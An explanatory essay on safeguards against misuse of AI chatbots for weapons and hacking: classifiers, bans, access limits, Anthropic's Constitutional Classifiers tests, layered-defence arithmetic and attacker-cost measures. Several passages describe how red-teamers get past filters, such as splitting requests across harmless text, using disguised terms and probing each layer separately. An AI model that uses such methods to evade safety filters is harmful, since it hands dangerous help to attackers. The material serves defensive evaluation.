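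Developers worry most about help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and increasingly about help with hacking. Besides training the model to refuse, they can screen its inputs and outputs, ban or slow down suspicious users, restrict who gets access, and keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

### How far each option depends on a model

Screening depends most on a model, because the classifier that does it is also a model. The theorems on filters apply to it, and Nasr and colleagues got past all four filters they attacked. But a classifier does make an attack harder, because the attacker has to get past it and still get a useful answer from the main model.

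Ordinary software enforces bans and rate limits, but usually only after a classifier flags the user. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the provider bans an account after five blocked requests, an attacker needs about 200 attempts, or 40 accounts. Opening that many accounts is easy if each requires only an email address, but hard if the provider asks for proof of identity. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade, and that OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges.

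Access limits don't depend on the model's behaviour, because a person without an account gets no answer. The provider does have to check identities properly, and an approved user can still misuse the system. Access limits can also make refusals less of an obstacle to legitimate research, because a provider can give verified scientists more than it gives the public. Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

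Leaving knowledge out of training is the only one of these measures that still helps after a jailbreak has worked, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. It is also the least proven. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) mentions early evidence that removing certain harmful sources from training data can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while it keeps benign ones, but says it is unclear how well this works in practice. Much dangerous knowledge is also useful for legitimate work, and a model with web search may be able to look up what its training left out. Developers can instead try to erase knowledge after training. This method, called unlearning, is cheaper, but researchers have shown that current versions are fragile.

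### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of screening. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers trained using a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, the list permits explaining school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for each entry, which are then translated, reworded and restyled as known jailbreaks to produce the training data. One classifier reads the prompt. The other reads the answer as the model produces it and estimates, after every token, whether the full answer will be harmful, so the system can cut it off partway.

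The aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a novice needs many correct answers and can't tell which ones are wrong. If an attack has an independent 60% chance of giving a usable answer for each of a project's ten steps, the novice gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. Willison was disappointed by this target because an attack that answers only some questions would also expose a concerning gap. His objection is strongest for an attacker with some training, who may be missing only one or two steps.

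In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. A software error made one report appear to meet that standard, because the system kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

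An improved version cut the success rate of generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while adding only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the compute required. These attacks were a static test set, and a public challenge in February 2025 was more demanding. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a protected model. For five days, no one got answers to all eight questions. Then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. They had some help that real attackers lack, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic fixed nothing during the challenge.

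In further testing reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), some attackers scattered a forbidden request across harmless text. Others got the model to answer in disguised terms, which a classifier that sees only the answer may not understand. Glukhov and colleagues had described this weakness in theory. Anthropic's new "exchange classifier" therefore reads the answer together with the prompt.

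To save computing power, the final system first applies a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the main model's internal activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. It adds about 3.5% as much computing cost as the older design. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and a universal one answered all eight:

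| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 1,736 hours. That is a good result but weak evidence for ranking the systems. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the older design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The two-stage system's count of zero also depends on who tested it, since experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

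Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the fall in refusals is smaller than that comparison suggests.

### The arithmetic of layers

Developers often defend such systems by pointing out that an attacker has to get past several layers. If two layers each miss 5% of attacks, and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. More generally, if each layer has a miss rate of m and the misses have a correlation of ρ,

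P(both miss) = m² + ρ · m · (1 − m)

With m = 5%, the joint miss rate is 0.25% at ρ = 0, 1.7% at ρ = 0.3 and 5% at ρ = 1, where the second layer adds nothing. Classifiers trained on the same data will probably miss some of the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on recorded attacks and found that the probe agreed less with an external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. These results are a good reason to build layers that work in different ways.

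But ρ describes a fixed collection of attacks, and an attacker can keep trying new ones. At a joint miss rate of 0.25%, they need about 400 random attempts to find an input that passes both layers. If the layers always give the same result for the same input, that input will keep working. If the attacker can see which layer blocked an attempt and can solve the two problems separately, the search takes only about 20 attempts for each layer, or 40 in total. A provider can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the attempt.

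The order of the layers matters too. In Anthropic's final system, the larger classifier sees only what the probe flags, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches it. If each stage independently missed 5%, this arrangement would miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%

The second stage in such a system saves money and prevents false alarms, but it can't catch what the first stage missed, so developers have to set the first stage to flag far more than they intend to block.

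Sharma and colleagues tested the layers of their prototype by replaying a sample of participants' prompts. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. This figure was probably low because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions. Safety training reduced it to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. Against these prompts, the instruction trained into the model contributed little, and most of the reduction came from the classifiers. Their relative contributions could differ for ordinary malicious requests, because the participants had been trying to get past all the layers.

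### Measuring the cost to the attacker

Since testers keep finding jailbreaks, some now report how much effort each one takes. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on one system, but over 7 hours on another released six months later, where the expert had to develop a new attack. Both figures are for biological misuse, one of the best-defended fields, and the institute found the safeguards against other kinds of request much easier to bypass.

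It also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its robustness (R² = 0.097), and attributed the differences in robustness mostly to how much work developers put into safeguards. In 2026 its team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Hacking is a different field, so this result doesn't show whether getting help with biological misuse now takes more or less effort.

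FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measures the dollar cost of finding a universal attack, which it defines as one that works on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions. The testers combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. According to the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI puts the cost for those models at more than $14,200.

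That last figure is the amount spent on a search that failed. By the rule of three, the same method could still succeed at an average cost of about $4,700, and a better method could be cheaper. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor. Counting only universal jailbreaks also leaves out attacks that get only a few dangerous answers. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco's researchers got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%.

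An attacker also needs only one suitable model. If several models can give the same help, the cost that matters is the lowest among them:

cost to the attacker = min(cost for model 1, cost for model 2, …)

On FAR.AI's figures, an attacker can get a harmful answer from Grok for $58. However much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on safeguards, that cost stays the same unless their models can provide useful information that Grok can't. If a model's weights are public, the user can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any classifier, and the developer can't patch copies that have already been downloaded.

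### From attacker effort to yearly risk

Knowing how many hours or dollars an attack takes doesn't show whether a system is safe enough to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use that figure to estimate yearly harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example covers novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

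First, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team (people paid to attack the system) tries to make it answer them. This gives E(r), the time it takes to get around the safeguards for r requests. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that time.

The experts also estimate the number of attempts per year, a, the damage from a success, D, the distribution f(t) of how long novices persist, and the chance p(t) of success after time t. The yearly risk is

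R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

Safeguards enter by slowing the novice down. If a novice with an unprotected assistant would make Q requests per day, then r requests take r/Q days, and

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

So a novice makes the same progress as before, but later. The result that matters is the uplift, which is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

Suppose 20 novices a year each persist for 100 days, and a success would cause $10 billion in damage. With an unprotected assistant, the chance of success is 1% after 30 days and 5% after 100. If getting around the safeguards adds 70 days to the first 30 days' worth of requests, a novice who gives up after 100 days only ever reaches 1%:

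| | Chance per attempt | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | $0.2 billion |
| Unprotected assistant | 5% | $10 billion |
| Safeguarded assistant | 1% | $2 billion |

The safeguards prevent $8 billion of expected damage, but the assistant still adds $1.8 billion. The developer releases the assistant only if that added damage is below a threshold set in advance.

The estimate can change overnight if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. E(r) then falls to almost nothing, and the chance of success starts rising back towards 5%. The rise is gradual because the novices still have to do the work. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of identifying the problem, which leaves about two months to notice it.

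### What breaks the estimate

The two months help only if the developer learns of the jailbreak, and people who intend to misuse one have every reason to keep it private. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that pays rewards for reports, searches the internet and even buys jailbreaks on black markets, but these measures would miss a small group that develops its own.

The calculation also assumes that harm builds up slowly. If a few answers are enough, or if the damage follows within days, a response that takes a month comes too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open question. The argument also doesn't cover experts or well-funded groups, because it relies on a prior claim that only novices gain dangerous help from the assistant. That claim becomes less plausible as models improve.

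Many of the inputs are guesses. Nobody has good data on how many people attempt such attacks each year. R is proportional to that number, so if the estimate is ten times too low, R will be too. The red team's results are better grounded, but they go out of date when attackers get new tools. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and recommend cautious assumptions and continuous testing.

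The simulation does err on the side of caution in treating a jailbroken assistant as if it had no safeguards, because jailbreaks can make a model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. A developer can't count on this drop in accuracy, however, because the UK AI Security Institute reports that models under its universal jailbreaks answer nearly as accurately as an unprotected model.

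### Whether a higher cost is enough

The argument for making attacks harder is that no policy brings the risk to zero. In the example, there is a 2% chance of at least one success per year even with no assistant. Most people who ask a chatbot about weapons are not experts and will not spend weeks on a jailbreak. Delay also gives governments and companies time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute writes of an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders see a dangerous capability coming and when malicious people can easily use it.

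However, once one person has spent seven hours or $14,200 finding a jailbreak, others can reuse it with almost no time or money until the developer fixes it. Either amount is also small for someone prepared to spend months on an attack, and $14,200 is within the budget of the novice in the safety case.

Average damage can also hide the risk people care about. The safeguarded assistant in the example cuts expected damage by 80% compared with an unprotected one, but with 20 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is still 18% per year. For fraud or ordinary malware, society can absorb some successes, and making them rarer is a sensible goal. If one success could kill a million people, even a 5% chance per year is intolerable.

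Making attacks harder is enough for such harms only if it brings the risk close to what it would be without the assistant, and if the developer can still withdraw access in time. If a developer can't show both, the remaining option is to withhold the capability from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it announced Mythos but withheld it from public release because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.
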